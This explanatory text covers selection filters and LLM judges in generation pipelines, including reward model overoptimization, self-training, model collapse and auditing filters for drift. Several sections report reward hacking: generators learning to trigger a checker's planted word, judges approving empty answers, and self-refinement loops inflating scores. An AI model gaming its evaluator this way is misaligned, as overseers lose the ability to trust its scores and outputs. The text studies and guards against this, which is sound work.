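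Raising the quality threshold can lower the average quality of the outputs that pass. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this average falls back to the unfiltered average as the threshold rises if the error in the quality score is heavy-tailed, is independent of quality, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. An error X is heavy-tailed if e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t, which means that large errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is thin enough, average quality keeps rising with the threshold, as long as quality has no upper limit.

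It isn't clear which case applies to real evaluators. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained to predict which outputs people prefer. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests thin tails. But the researchers could observe only the scores, not the errors, and they think the errors are unlikely to be independent of quality.

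The error of a judge that grades from 1 to 10 is limited by the scale, but the judge can still give a bad output a 10. The share of bad outputs among the 10s limits how much selection can improve the results. This is the ceiling described earlier for best-of-N and thresholded resampling.

### Best-of-N with an imperfect score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings of so many outputs would have been expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and used each one to choose the best of N outputs. As N grew, the large model's scores for the chosen outputs first rose and then fell.

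The researchers described the gain in quality with the formula

gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N).

Here d measures how strongly best-of-N changes the distribution of outputs, α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how fast the evaluator's errors offset that rise. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. The team chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

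The peak is fairly flat because d grows slowly, from 1.2 with 10 candidates to 1.9 with 100 and 2.4 with 1,000. If quality peaks at 100 candidates, the formula gives 86 per cent of the maximum gain with 10 and 92 per cent with 1,000. Stopping before the peak therefore saves a lot of compute and loses little quality.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors quality always rises with the score. Some errors must have had heavier tails or depended on the kind of output. Evaluators trained on more comparisons did better, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, and its quality peaked at almost the same point.

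*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how the peak gain depends on the number of labelled comparisons, M. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and evaluators with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters each chose among up to 8,192 responses to 128 new prompts. The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(ln M). Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6, so each additional label of the same kind adds less. For the smallest evaluator, ln M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, compared with 0.992), so the slow growth is more certain than the exact curve.

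The paper's theory also implies that the best number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to M, so an evaluator trained on few labels is suitable only for choosing among a modest number of candidates. A reward model defined quality in both experiments, so neither shows at what point people would have noticed a decline.

### Less extreme selection

Soft best-of-N reduces selection pressure by choosing a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(c × score). If c is 2 and two candidates score 9 and 8, the one scoring 9 has an 88 per cent chance of being chosen. As c increases, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

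The evidence for this kind of hedging is mixed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that hedging clearly outperformed best-of-N once selection strength was tuned. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidate actions for models that control robots. No single value of c was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

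Another method lowers the scores of unusual candidates because the evaluator is more likely to misjudge them. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N on school mathematics questions rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, while the accuracy of this cautious version kept rising. The method also risks penalising outputs that are unusual because they are original, which would matter more for a story or a song than for a mathematics answer.

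### Searching for better audio

Audio super-resolution adds the high frequencies missing from a recording, for example one made over an old telephone line. Many different high-frequency sounds are compatible with the same input, so the generator's results vary and can change a word or the speaker's voice. Jin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling for Diffusion-based Audio Super-resolution*, generated 120 versions of each of 200 speech recordings and selected one by various scores. These are the results for recordings limited to 4 kHz:

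| Selected by | WER | Speaker similarity | Aesthetics score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No selection | 26.3% | 0.370 | 4.74 |
| Aesthetics score | 14.4% | 0.493 | 5.23 |
| Speaker similarity | 16.1% | 0.573 | 5.11 |
| WER | 9.9% | 0.463 | 5.05 |
| Average rank on all three | 10.6% | 0.540 | 5.20 |
| Original recording, for comparison | 12.5% | 0.510 | 4.74 |

Selecting by each score gave the best results on the quality that score measures. With selection by aesthetics or speaker similarity, the improvement in word error rate (WER) levelled off or reversed beyond about 8 to 16 candidates. Even with 120 candidates, WER was still much lower with either score than with no selection. The selected recordings still had more word errors than the originals.

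Average rank gave nearly the best result on all three measures, partly because WER was both one of the three scores in the average and one of the evaluation measures. No listeners took part in the evaluation. The result supports including every important quality in the selection, but it doesn't show that averaging protects qualities that aren't scored.

Even when the researchers selected the version whose frequency spectrum was closest to that of the true high-quality recording, the WER often got worse as the spectral match improved. A small spectral error can change a consonant, while a larger one elsewhere may be harmless.

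The researchers also tried a local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to the generator's initial random noise and keeps the better version. It explored a narrower range of outputs and was less prone to overfitting, but with average rank its WER was 15.2 per cent, compared with 10.6 per cent for independent draws.

### Revising until the score rises

A revision loop can exploit the evaluator's errors with only a few outputs, because each new version responds directly to the evaluator's comments. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 23 human-written college application essays. The same model acted as judge and author. The judge graded each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, the author rewrote it, and the loop ran five times.

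Three human annotators graded every version using the same rubric. They saw one essay at a time, and none of them graded two versions of the same essay. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which stopped improving and then fell in the last round. Judge and human scores continued to rise together only for grammar and punctuation. Human scores for depth, detail and style did not improve or fell after the first revision.

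The conversation history seems to have caused much of the inflation. When a fresh copy of the same judge graded each essay without the history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the judge and author saw different numbers of earlier versions. It was largest when both saw the last three versions, but it appeared even when both saw only one.

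GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human scores for its later essays were rising. Both models are now old, so the size of the effect may differ today. Anthropic's web design loop showed a similar pattern, though the evidence is only one person's impression. When a pipeline chooses among its stored versions at the end, it should use a judge that hasn't seen the revision history.

### Training on accepted outputs

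So far the generator itself has stayed the same. In self-training, the accepted outputs change it:

1. The generator draws several outputs for each prompt.
2. The filter accepts some of them and rejects the rest.
3. The designer fine-tunes the generator on the accepted outputs, or on pairs of accepted and rejected ones.
4. The new generator produces the outputs for the next round.

If the new generator reproduced the accepted outputs exactly, each round would multiply the odds of an acceptable output by T/F, where T and F are the true and false acceptance rates. With the earlier values of 80 and 25 per cent, the share of acceptable outputs would rise from 60 per cent to 83 per cent after one round and 94 per cent after two. Real training transfers only part of this improvement, as the mixed results from fine-tuning speech models on their best recordings showed.

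The same calculation applies to any fault that makes the evaluator more likely to accept a text. If 2 per cent of texts contain an invented quotation, and the filter accepts 90 per cent of those texts but only 60 per cent of the others, the odds of an invented quotation grow by half in each round. After five rounds, 13 per cent of texts would contain one, and after ten rounds, 54 per cent. If the filter accepted both kinds of text at the same rate, the share would stay at 2 per cent.

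*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Yuan, Pang and colleagues, made this kind of loop widely known. A Llama 2 model wrote several responses to each prompt and graded them itself. The researchers then used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-graded responses to its lowest-graded ones, and the updated model repeated the process. Another language model judged the test behind the main results, so it is unclear how much of the gain people would have noticed.

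### How far a model can improve on its own verdicts

Results on logic puzzles are clearer because a program can check the solutions. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. The model judged each of its solutions several times. A solution became a positive example if the share of acceptances reached a threshold, such as 60 per cent, and a negative example if the share of rejections did. The rest were discarded.

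The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with two to eight people. The first round of training used only puzzles with two or three people.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round on its own verdicts | 40.7% |
| One round, with revisions after feedback | 42.2% |
| Three rounds on its own verdicts | 44.1% |
| Own verdicts, first on easy puzzles and then on harder ones | 44.8% |
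| One round with the correct answers | 46.6% |
| Correct answers, first on easy puzzles and then on harder ones | 53.3% |

Self-training helped, but the gains shrank quickly. The first round added 9.7 percentage points, the second 2.6 and the third 0.8. The remaining like-for-like gap between self-training and training on correct answers is about 6 points after one round and 8.5 after training on easy and then harder puzzles. The paper reports a gap of 8 to 13 points, but this range compares some single rounds of self-training with two rounds using correct answers.

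The timing of the correct answers made a large difference. When the model used them only for the easy puzzles and its own verdicts for the harder ones, it reached 48.0 per cent at best. When it used its own verdicts for the easy puzzles and correct answers for the harder ones, it reached 53.3 per cent, the same as with correct answers throughout. A designer who has reliable labels for only one round may therefore get more from them in the last round, though this result comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle.

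Model size also mattered. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma rose from 47.5 to 52.8 per cent by revising its own solutions, just below the 53.6 per cent it reached with one round of correct answers. The 1-billion-parameter version got worse at most settings because its verdicts were too unreliable.

The 4-billion-parameter model improved much less when trained on more varied prompts, many of which had no answer that a program could check. Its accuracy rose from 75.8 to 77.4 per cent on one set of mathematics problems and fell from 89.2 to 89.0 per cent on another. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't distinguish sound solutions from plausible but flawed ones, although the different mix of prompts may also have contributed.

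### Random errors and errors that the generator can learn

Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the evaluator than a few rounds of fine-tuning does. The generator produces outputs, the evaluator rewards those it accepts, and each update makes rewarded outputs more likely. This can continue for hundreds or thousands of updates, which gives the generator many chances to produce flawed outputs that the evaluator accepts.

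*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and concludes that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. In a simplified theory, the speed of learning is proportional to T − F, so the generator learns nothing if the two rates are equal and gets worse if F is higher.

In one experiment, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of mathematics questions. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.9 per cent without reversed rewards. Other models tolerated less noise, and a Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30 per cent of questions were wrong. Random errors can also reduce final accuracy if the training budget is fixed. At the same value of T − F, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections.

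Errors that the generator can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted any answer containing a certain word, the generator's accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent when the checker worked properly. With a different word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. When a word triggered the error only half the time, the generator didn't learn to use it.

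Occasional use of a reliable checker gave limited protection. Using it at one in every ten training steps was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the generator kept producing the word.

Natural weaknesses can have the same effect. Some language-model judges can be led to approve empty answers, and a generator may come across such a weakness during training. However, a generator cannot exploit every repeated error. When the tests for some programming tasks were too lenient, wrong programs that passed raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate tests barely changed.

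A model's own mistakes fall somewhere between these cases. Zhu and colleagues replaced correct answers in the training data with wrong ones that the model had produced. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Knowing the exact error rate didn't help to correct for the loss. This is a risk for self-grading, because models often accept their own errors.

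Rewarding agreement among the model's own answers carries a similar risk. In one case, only 37 per cent of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92 per cent of the rewards were right because most wrong answers differed from the majority and so earned no reward. This protection disappears as training makes the answers more alike. In another case, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within 260 updates while the measured reward kept rising. Correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented a collapse, but only when researchers chose those problems carefully rather than at random.

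Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Many of the results on learned errors come from a single generator and judge. They show which errors a generator can learn, but not how often it would learn them in a pipeline for stories or speech.

### When filtering prevents model collapse

Training on unfiltered outputs has its own risk, model collapse, in which a model trained on generated data performs worse than the model that generated it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) shows that even an imperfect filter can prevent this.

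Their theory covers a task with two possible labels, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. If a share e of the generated labels is wrong, the filter passes (1 − e)T correct labels and eF wrong ones. The correct ones are in the majority if

e < T / (T + F).

A simple classifier trained on unlimited data reaches the best possible accuracy below this breakdown point, but learns the opposite of the correct labels above it. The breakdown point is 50 per cent without a filter. It rises to 76 per cent when T is 80 per cent and F is 25 per cent, so the method can work even if three-quarters of the generated labels are wrong.

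The main condition is that the errors don't follow a pattern that the new model can learn. Correct labels can outweigh wrong ones only if both occur for similar inputs. If the generator mislabels every sarcastic review and the filter accepts those labels, more data of the same kind will only reinforce the mistake. The theory is therefore compatible with the collapses that Gupta and Joshi describe.

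The researchers then tested the idea on a task with numerical answers, computing the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of small matrices. A model trained on 200,000 correct examples generated 10 million new ones. A second model trained on all 10 million did worse than the first. When a perfect checker removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled. The second model matched the first when the filter accepted all the right answers and roughly half of the wrong ones.

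The generator couldn't do this filtering using the likelihood it assigned to each answer. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was within 1 per cent of the true values for 60.4 per cent of the matrices. Picking the most likely candidate gave an accurate answer for only 19.2 per cent, slightly less than the 20.2 per cent when it produced a single answer.

Self-selection worked better for news summaries. A Llama 2 model trained on one-eighth of a dataset wrote summaries for all the articles in it. A copy of Llama 2 was then trained on the summaries to which the first model had assigned the highest likelihood, and it outperformed the first model. Selection by a newer Llama 3 model, which wrote better summaries itself, worked about as well as random selection.

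Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to what the filter chose from. For the matrices, it chose among answers to the same question, which added no new information. For the news, it chose among pairs of articles and summaries, and most of the articles were new to the generator. The evaluation counted the words each result shared with a human-written summary, so it isn't clear whether readers would have preferred the results.

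A designer can estimate the breakdown point from a labelled sample before training a model. In the experiments, filters with a higher T/(T + F), a ratio adapted for summaries, generally produced better models. With a weak filter, more data wasn't always better. In one simulation, a model trained on about 10,000 accepted examples did better than models trained on more.

### Lost variety

Self-training can raise a generator's average score while narrowing the range of things it can do. Qi and colleagues found that their models became more likely to solve a puzzle in one attempt, but hardly more likely to solve it at least once in 32 attempts. The training seems mostly to have increased how often the models produced solutions they could already find.

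The loss can be large without lowering the average. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison that pooled three models trained on their own signals. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of problems and learned to solve only 0.7 per cent, while their accuracy on a single attempt stayed the same or rose. In an audio experiment, about two-thirds of the improvement came from a single template of speech sounds.

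A pipeline that draws several candidates per prompt can solve fewer prompts after training, even if the generator's single-attempt success rate rises. For example, if a generator solves each of 100 prompts in 30 per cent of attempts, a pipeline with ten attempts per prompt and a perfect filter would solve about 97 of them. If training then raised the success rate to 95 per cent on 50 prompts and reduced it to zero on the other 50, single-attempt success would rise to 48 per cent, but the pipeline would solve only 50 prompts with ten attempts each.

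Comparing the success rate for one attempt with the rate for many attempts, before and after each training round, would reveal this loss. Limiting the number of accepted outputs per prompt may help, since easy prompts otherwise supply most of the training data. For speech or stories, where variety is part of quality, the designer should also compare the range of voices, styles or subjects in the accepted outputs with the range in all candidates.

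### Discarding low scores or training on them with a label

Discarding outputs removes faults from the training set but also makes it smaller, and the speech experiment by Yamauchi's team suggested that the loss of data can cancel most of the benefit.

Conditioning avoids this loss by training the generator on every recording, with the recording's quality score as an extra input. The generator can then learn words, accents and instruments from poor recordings while associating their noise with low scores. After training, the pipeline sets the score input to a high value when generating new audio.

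In 2025, Tjandra and colleagues, who developed the Audiobox-Aesthetics scores, compared conditioning with discarding for generating speech, music and other sounds. Conditioning gave better sound quality and kept the output closer to the requested text. Conditioning requires access to the generator's training, so it can't be used in a pipeline that relies on someone else's finished model.

Conditioning doesn't correct the evaluator's errors. If the evaluator gives high scores to recordings with an unnaturally smooth voice, the generator will produce that voice whenever the pipeline requests high quality. Requesting the highest score also selects strongly, because few training recordings have that score, and a larger share of them may have received it by mistake. It would make sense to generate audio at several requested scores and let listeners choose among them.

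## Detecting when the filter no longer matches human judgement

A filter that once agreed with people can drift even if nobody changes the threshold. Drift is a growing difference between what the filter accepts and what people would accept. It has four main causes that need different responses, so a designer has to find out what changed as well as whether the filter still works.

### What causes drift

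New users may bring harder prompts, which lowers the share of acceptable candidates. The generator may also become stronger, which makes its errors harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all the error rates in their review come from fixed sets of outputs, whereas a generator in training keeps producing new kinds of output. Tests on fixed outputs may therefore understate how often an evaluator accepts exploitable errors, although nobody has measured this directly during training.

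A change in the evaluator can be harder to notice. Many pipelines use a judge model through a company's online service, and the company may update the model without announcing it. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge and found that scores rose by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Because judges give so many outputs an 8 or a 9, such a shift could move many of them across a threshold.

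Drift can also build up when the designer trains both the generator and the evaluator on the filter's output. The generator learns to make the errors that the evaluator accepts, and the evaluator learns to rate those errors as good. The two models increasingly agree, so the filter appears to improve.

*ImageRSI* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) describes some precautions against this drift. The system generates images, has a judge model check them, and retrains the judge on the collected records. The training data contains newly written scores and reasons instead of the old judge's decisions, and a new judge must pass an evaluation before it replaces the old one. A separate model measures the final results, and its verdicts never reach the generator. However, a model also writes the training scores, and the researchers haven't yet run the full cycle repeatedly, so it isn't known whether these precautions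 prevent drift over many rounds.

Finally, people may change their minds about what is acceptable. The filter then continues to apply an outdated standard.

### How people's standards change

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine professional developers build automatic checks for a language model that extracted names from 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, and the developers graded a sample of outputs as good or bad. The tool wrote several checks for each criterion, either as code or as prompts for a judge model, and kept the one that best matched the grades.

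The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, an effect the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One developer twice mentioned giving a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

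The sessions lasted only 45 to 75 minutes, so the study can't show how long such changes continue. Shankar's team doubts that criteria ever settle completely, because the developers adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw. If criteria do depend on outputs in this way, a new generator can change the human standard as well as the outputs.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. A language model generated six of the ideas in each round. The seventh was the same human-written idea both times, but the participants didn't know it would return.

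The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, with a 95 per cent interval of −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. Individual ratings were so much less stable that only a change of more than about 4.4 points would be clear evidence that one person's opinion had changed. The weight that participants gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed about the same.

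Between the rounds, the team adjusted a language-model evaluator to match the first ratings and used it to choose the new AI-generated ideas. The apparent improvement disappeared once the team corrected for how much each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed. This correction is noisy because each person re-rated only one idea, so adjusting the evaluator may still have helped a little. But a designer who sees human ratings rise after changing an evaluator can't assume that the outputs got better.

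More recent work makes revising the criteria part of the design process. *Who's Keeping Score?*, a 2026 paper on a scoring tool called Attune, derives criteria by comparing outputs with the same score and outputs with different scores. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewing a chatbot rubric made its criteria more descriptive, and found disagreements with the judge when they saw the judge's scores beside the outputs. Showing people the scores helps them revise a rubric, but measuring the filter's accuracy requires separate labels from people who haven't seen the scores.

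### Why the acceptance rate can't reveal drift

The acceptance rate is easy to monitor because it requires no human labels. But it depends on the quality of the candidates as well as on the filter. If p is the share of acceptable candidates, and T and F are the true and false acceptance rates, the acceptance rate is

s = pT + (1 − p)F,

which gives

p = (s − F) / (T − F).

Suppose that T is 0.9 and F is 0.3, and the acceptance rate rises from 66 to 78 per cent. By the formula, the share of acceptable candidates rose from 60 to 80 per cent. But if the evaluator has become more lenient and F is now 0.6, the share is still 60 per cent.

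| Situation | F | Acceptance rate | Acceptable candidates | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 0.3 | 66% | 60% | 82% |
| Better generator | 0.3 | 78% | 80% | 92% |
| More lenient evaluator | 0.6 | 78% | 60% | 69% |
| Worse generator and more lenient evaluator | 0.6 | 66% | 20% | 27% |

A stable acceptance rate isn't reassuring either. In the last row, the filter still accepts 66 per cent of candidates, but nearly three-quarters of the accepted outputs are now bad. A sudden change in the acceptance rate is a good reason for an audit, but only information about T and F can explain it.

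### Blind samples of accepted and rejected outputs

An audit should start with human judgements of recent outputs. The designer draws one random sample from the accepted outputs and another from the rejected ones, mixes them, and hides the scores and the filter's decisions from the raters. The pipeline therefore has to save at least some rejected outputs.

The accepted sample measures precision, and the rejected sample shows how many good outputs the filter discards. If people accept a share a of the accepted sample and a share r of the rejected one, then

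T = sa / (sa + (1 − s)r)

F = s(1 − a) / (s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − r)).

In the example with an acceptance rate of 78 per cent, suppose people approve 138 of 200 accepted outputs and 27 of 100 rejected ones. T is then 0.90 and F is 0.60, so the filter has become more lenient. If the generator had improved instead, people would have approved about 185 of the accepted outputs and 36 of the rejected ones.

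The sample size depends on how small a share of bad outputs the audit has to detect. If people find no bad outputs in a random sample of 300 accepted outputs, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of all accepted outputs are bad, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. One bad output in the sample raises that bound to 1.6 per cent.

Comparing two audits takes more labels. A designer needs labels for about 430 accepted outputs in each audit to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in precision from 95 to 90 per cent.

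A random sample can detect a large loss of precision, whatever its cause, but it easily misses rare faults. A fault that affects 1 in 200 accepted outputs has a 22 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 300. The sample also can't show whether a new disagreement comes from the filter or from the raters. To find out, the designer can include outputs that the same people judged in an earlier audit. Zhang's results suggest averaging over many of these repeated judgements, since one person's ratings vary so much.

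### Control items with known labels

The pipeline regularly sends the evaluator control items, which are fixed outputs with known human labels. A change in the generator can't affect these items' scores, so any lasting change in their scores beyond normal variation must come from the evaluator. The set should include good and bad outputs, and the designer should never use them for training or as examples in the evaluator's prompt.

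Frequent checks can cause false alarms. Li tested a common approach that compares recent judge scores with human labels after every new score, using a 5 per cent significance level each time. This approach raised a false alarm on 75 per cent of data streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets on the difference between the judge's score and the human label for each control item. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the stake will ever grow to 20 is at most 5 per cent. The designer can therefore check after every item. Because the method has to test each criterion for both higher and lower scores, the threshold for an alarm is 40 with one criterion and rises as more are added.

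A similar process monitors the quality of the pipeline's new outputs. If both processes raise an alarm at nearly the same time, the method attributes the drift to the judge. It correctly attributed the switch between Gemini models in all 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify, but the method attributed it correctly in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot responses, and in all 240 runs on summaries.

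If the judge scores control items too rarely, a change in the judge can at first look like a fall in the quality of new outputs. The method also attributes the problem to the judge whenever both alarms occur close together, so it can miss a generator that got worse at the same time.

Control items also test only the kinds of output they contain, as a study of generated charts illustrates. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models* (October 2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues trained a model that both draws charts from text requests and checks them. The part that checks images, called the "reader", answered questions such as whether a bar had the requested value. The researchers tested the reader on charts drawn by programs, which they had verified against the requests. These charts met every requirement, so any rejection was an error by the reader. They used the resulting error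 rates to correct the reader's estimates of how well the model drew its own charts.

Over four rounds of training, the reader's accuracy on the correct charts rose from 87.1 to 99.3 per cent. Correct charts can only be used to measure false rejections, so the team also tested the reader on charts with one property deliberately changed. Its accuracy on questions affected by the change rose from 55.6 to 87.4 per cent.

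People then checked 392 requirements in 196 charts the model had drawn, without knowing the reader's answers or which version had drawn each chart. The reader accepted 34.1 per cent of the requirements that people judged as not met, both originally and after three rounds. It had become less likely to reject correct details but no better at catching the model's own errors, although the control items suggested a large improvement in both. A designer can reduce this problem by taking some of the bad control items from the generator's real failures and adding new ones after each update.

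### A second evaluator

A second evaluator with a different origin can check far more outputs than people can. If its agreement with the main evaluator suddenly falls, at least one of the models has changed or the pipeline is producing a new kind of output. The second evaluator should stay on the same version throughout the comparison, and its judgements shouldn't influence training.

Wang and colleagues used an unrelated model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, alongside a frozen copy of their original reader. On the main test, the chart structure score given by the frozen reader fell from 87.3 per cent at the start to 85.4 per cent after four rounds. The score given by the outside model rose from 90.1 to 91.9 per cent over the first three rounds, so part of the apparent decline may have come from the frozen reader.

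The two evaluators also gave very different starting scores for text in the charts. The frozen reader marked 56.8 per cent of the text requirements as met, while the outside model marked 23.9 per cent. Both evaluators' scores showed a large improvement, so the change in each one's scores is more informative than a direct comparison of the two.

A second evaluator misses any error that it shares with the first, and models from different companies share many errors. People who check only the outputs on which the two evaluators disagree would never see these errors, so the designer should also send them a random sample of outputs on which the evaluators agree.

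### Separate figures for each type of prompt

The audit should also report each type of prompt separately, because an overall average can hide a problem with one of them, as in the earlier example of English and German recordings. Li tested a case where quality declined on only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline, even when a strong judge scored 30 per cent of outputs. Separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same number of scores.

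A filter's agreement with people can depend as much on the type of requirement as on the type of prompt. Before training their chart model, Wang and colleagues checked 210 requirements by hand and found that the automatic reader agreed with people on 76.2 per cent. Agreement was 88 per cent for chart structure and for matching values and colours to the right labels, but only 47 per cent for text. The team therefore added a separate program to read the text.

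Each separate figure needs its own sample. If a designer divides 300 accepted outputs equally among ten types of prompt and finds no bad outputs among the 30 for one type, this shows only that the bad share for that type is below about 10 per cent. It makes sense to take larger samples from new types of prompt and those where mistakes would do the most harm, and to weight the results when calculating the overall figure. Separate figures won't show a problem in a group that nobody thought to define, so raters should note any fault that seems to recur.

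### Correcting the judge's estimates with a few human labels

People can label only a small sample of the outputs. Several methods therefore combine these labels with the judge's scores for all outputs to estimate the share that is acceptable.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula for p given above, which Rogan and Gladen developed in 1978 for screening tests. With T at 0.9 and F at 0.3, the uncorrected acceptance rate overstates the share of acceptable outputs if that share is below 75 per cent and understates it if the share is higher. The corrected estimate also needs a wider margin of error, because T and F come from a limited number of labels. If every output has a judge verdict, the approximate variance is

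[(1 − p)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + p² T(1 − T)/m₁] / (T − F)²,

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled outputs that are unacceptable and acceptable.

Suppose the acceptance rate is 78 per cent and T and F are each estimated from 100 labelled outputs. The corrected estimate is 80 per cent, but Lee's 95 per cent interval, which includes a small-sample adjustment, runs from about 72 to 90 per cent. A weak judge makes the interval much wider because the calculation divides by (T − F)².

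Using the judge isn't always better than averaging the human labels alone. If T and 1 − F are equal, the correction can reduce the variance only if both are above about 85 per cent. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on comparisons between chatbots was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on a different set of comparisons.

The correction still works if the share of acceptable outputs has changed, but not if T or F has. Applying the old error rates then can make the estimate worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with two models that answered biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates put it 33 points behind,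 because the judge was much worse at checking Gemma's answers.

A method called PPI++ avoids relying on old error rates. It starts with the share of acceptable outputs in a fresh labelled sample and adjusts for how typical that sample was:

estimate = human acceptance rate + λ × (filter's rate on all outputs − filter's rate on the sample).

The best λ depends on how well the filter agrees with people. For example, suppose that people accept 58 per cent of a random sample of candidates, while the filter accepts 75 per cent of the sample and 78 per cent of all candidates, so the sample was probably slightly worse than average. If F has risen to 0.6, the best λ is about 0.42, and the estimate is 58 + 0.42 × 3, or 59.3 per cent.

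If the filter is barely better than chance, λ is close to zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels and the gain is small. If T is 0.9, p is 60 per cent and there are judge verdicts for a very large number of outputs, the PPI++ interval is about 22 per cent narrower than the interval from human labels alone when F is 0.3, and about 7 per cent narrower when F is 0.6.

PPI++ needs a random sample from the current generator. In Fiedler's biology example, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting T − F with a confidence interval for each generator, and treating every estimate with caution if the value is low or differs clearly between generators. Lee's correction is useful for monitoring drift between audits if control items and recent labels suggest that the evaluator's error rates are stable. PPI++ with new labels is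 safer after the generator or evaluator changes.

### Choosing a response

The pattern of results usually suggests a cause, although more than one thing may have changed at once.

| What the audit finds | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Control scores have shifted, but good items still score higher than bad ones | The evaluator changed | Move the threshold |
| Control scores are stable, but the evaluator can't separate good new outputs from bad ones | The generator or its prompts changed | Replace the evaluator |
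| People now reject outputs that they used to accept | The human standard changed | Relabel the outputs |
| The same fault becomes more common after each training round | The models learned from the filter's errors | Return to earlier models |
| Too many accepted outputs are bad, and the cause is unclear | Unknown | Stop automatic release |

Moving the threshold is enough only if the evaluator still ranks outputs well. If the evaluator needs replacing, the designer can test possible replacements on the audit's labelled outputs. If the service offers fixed model versions, using one prevents unannounced updates. Before a planned update, the designer can run the old and new versions on the same labelled outputs and choose a new threshold.

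When people have changed their standard, they should first agree on new instructions and relabel a sample. The designer can then revise the rubric, but must check that the judge follows the revision. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of rubric criteria for 1,000 health conversations while keeping the responses the same. The judge's verdict should have reversed every time, but did in only 16.8 per cent of the pairs for Gemma and 32.2 per cent for Llama. Some of the reversed criteria may have been unclear because a small language model wrote them, although the researchers checked them by hand. If a revised rubric barely changes the verdicts on relabelled outputs, the designer needs another threshold or another evaluator.

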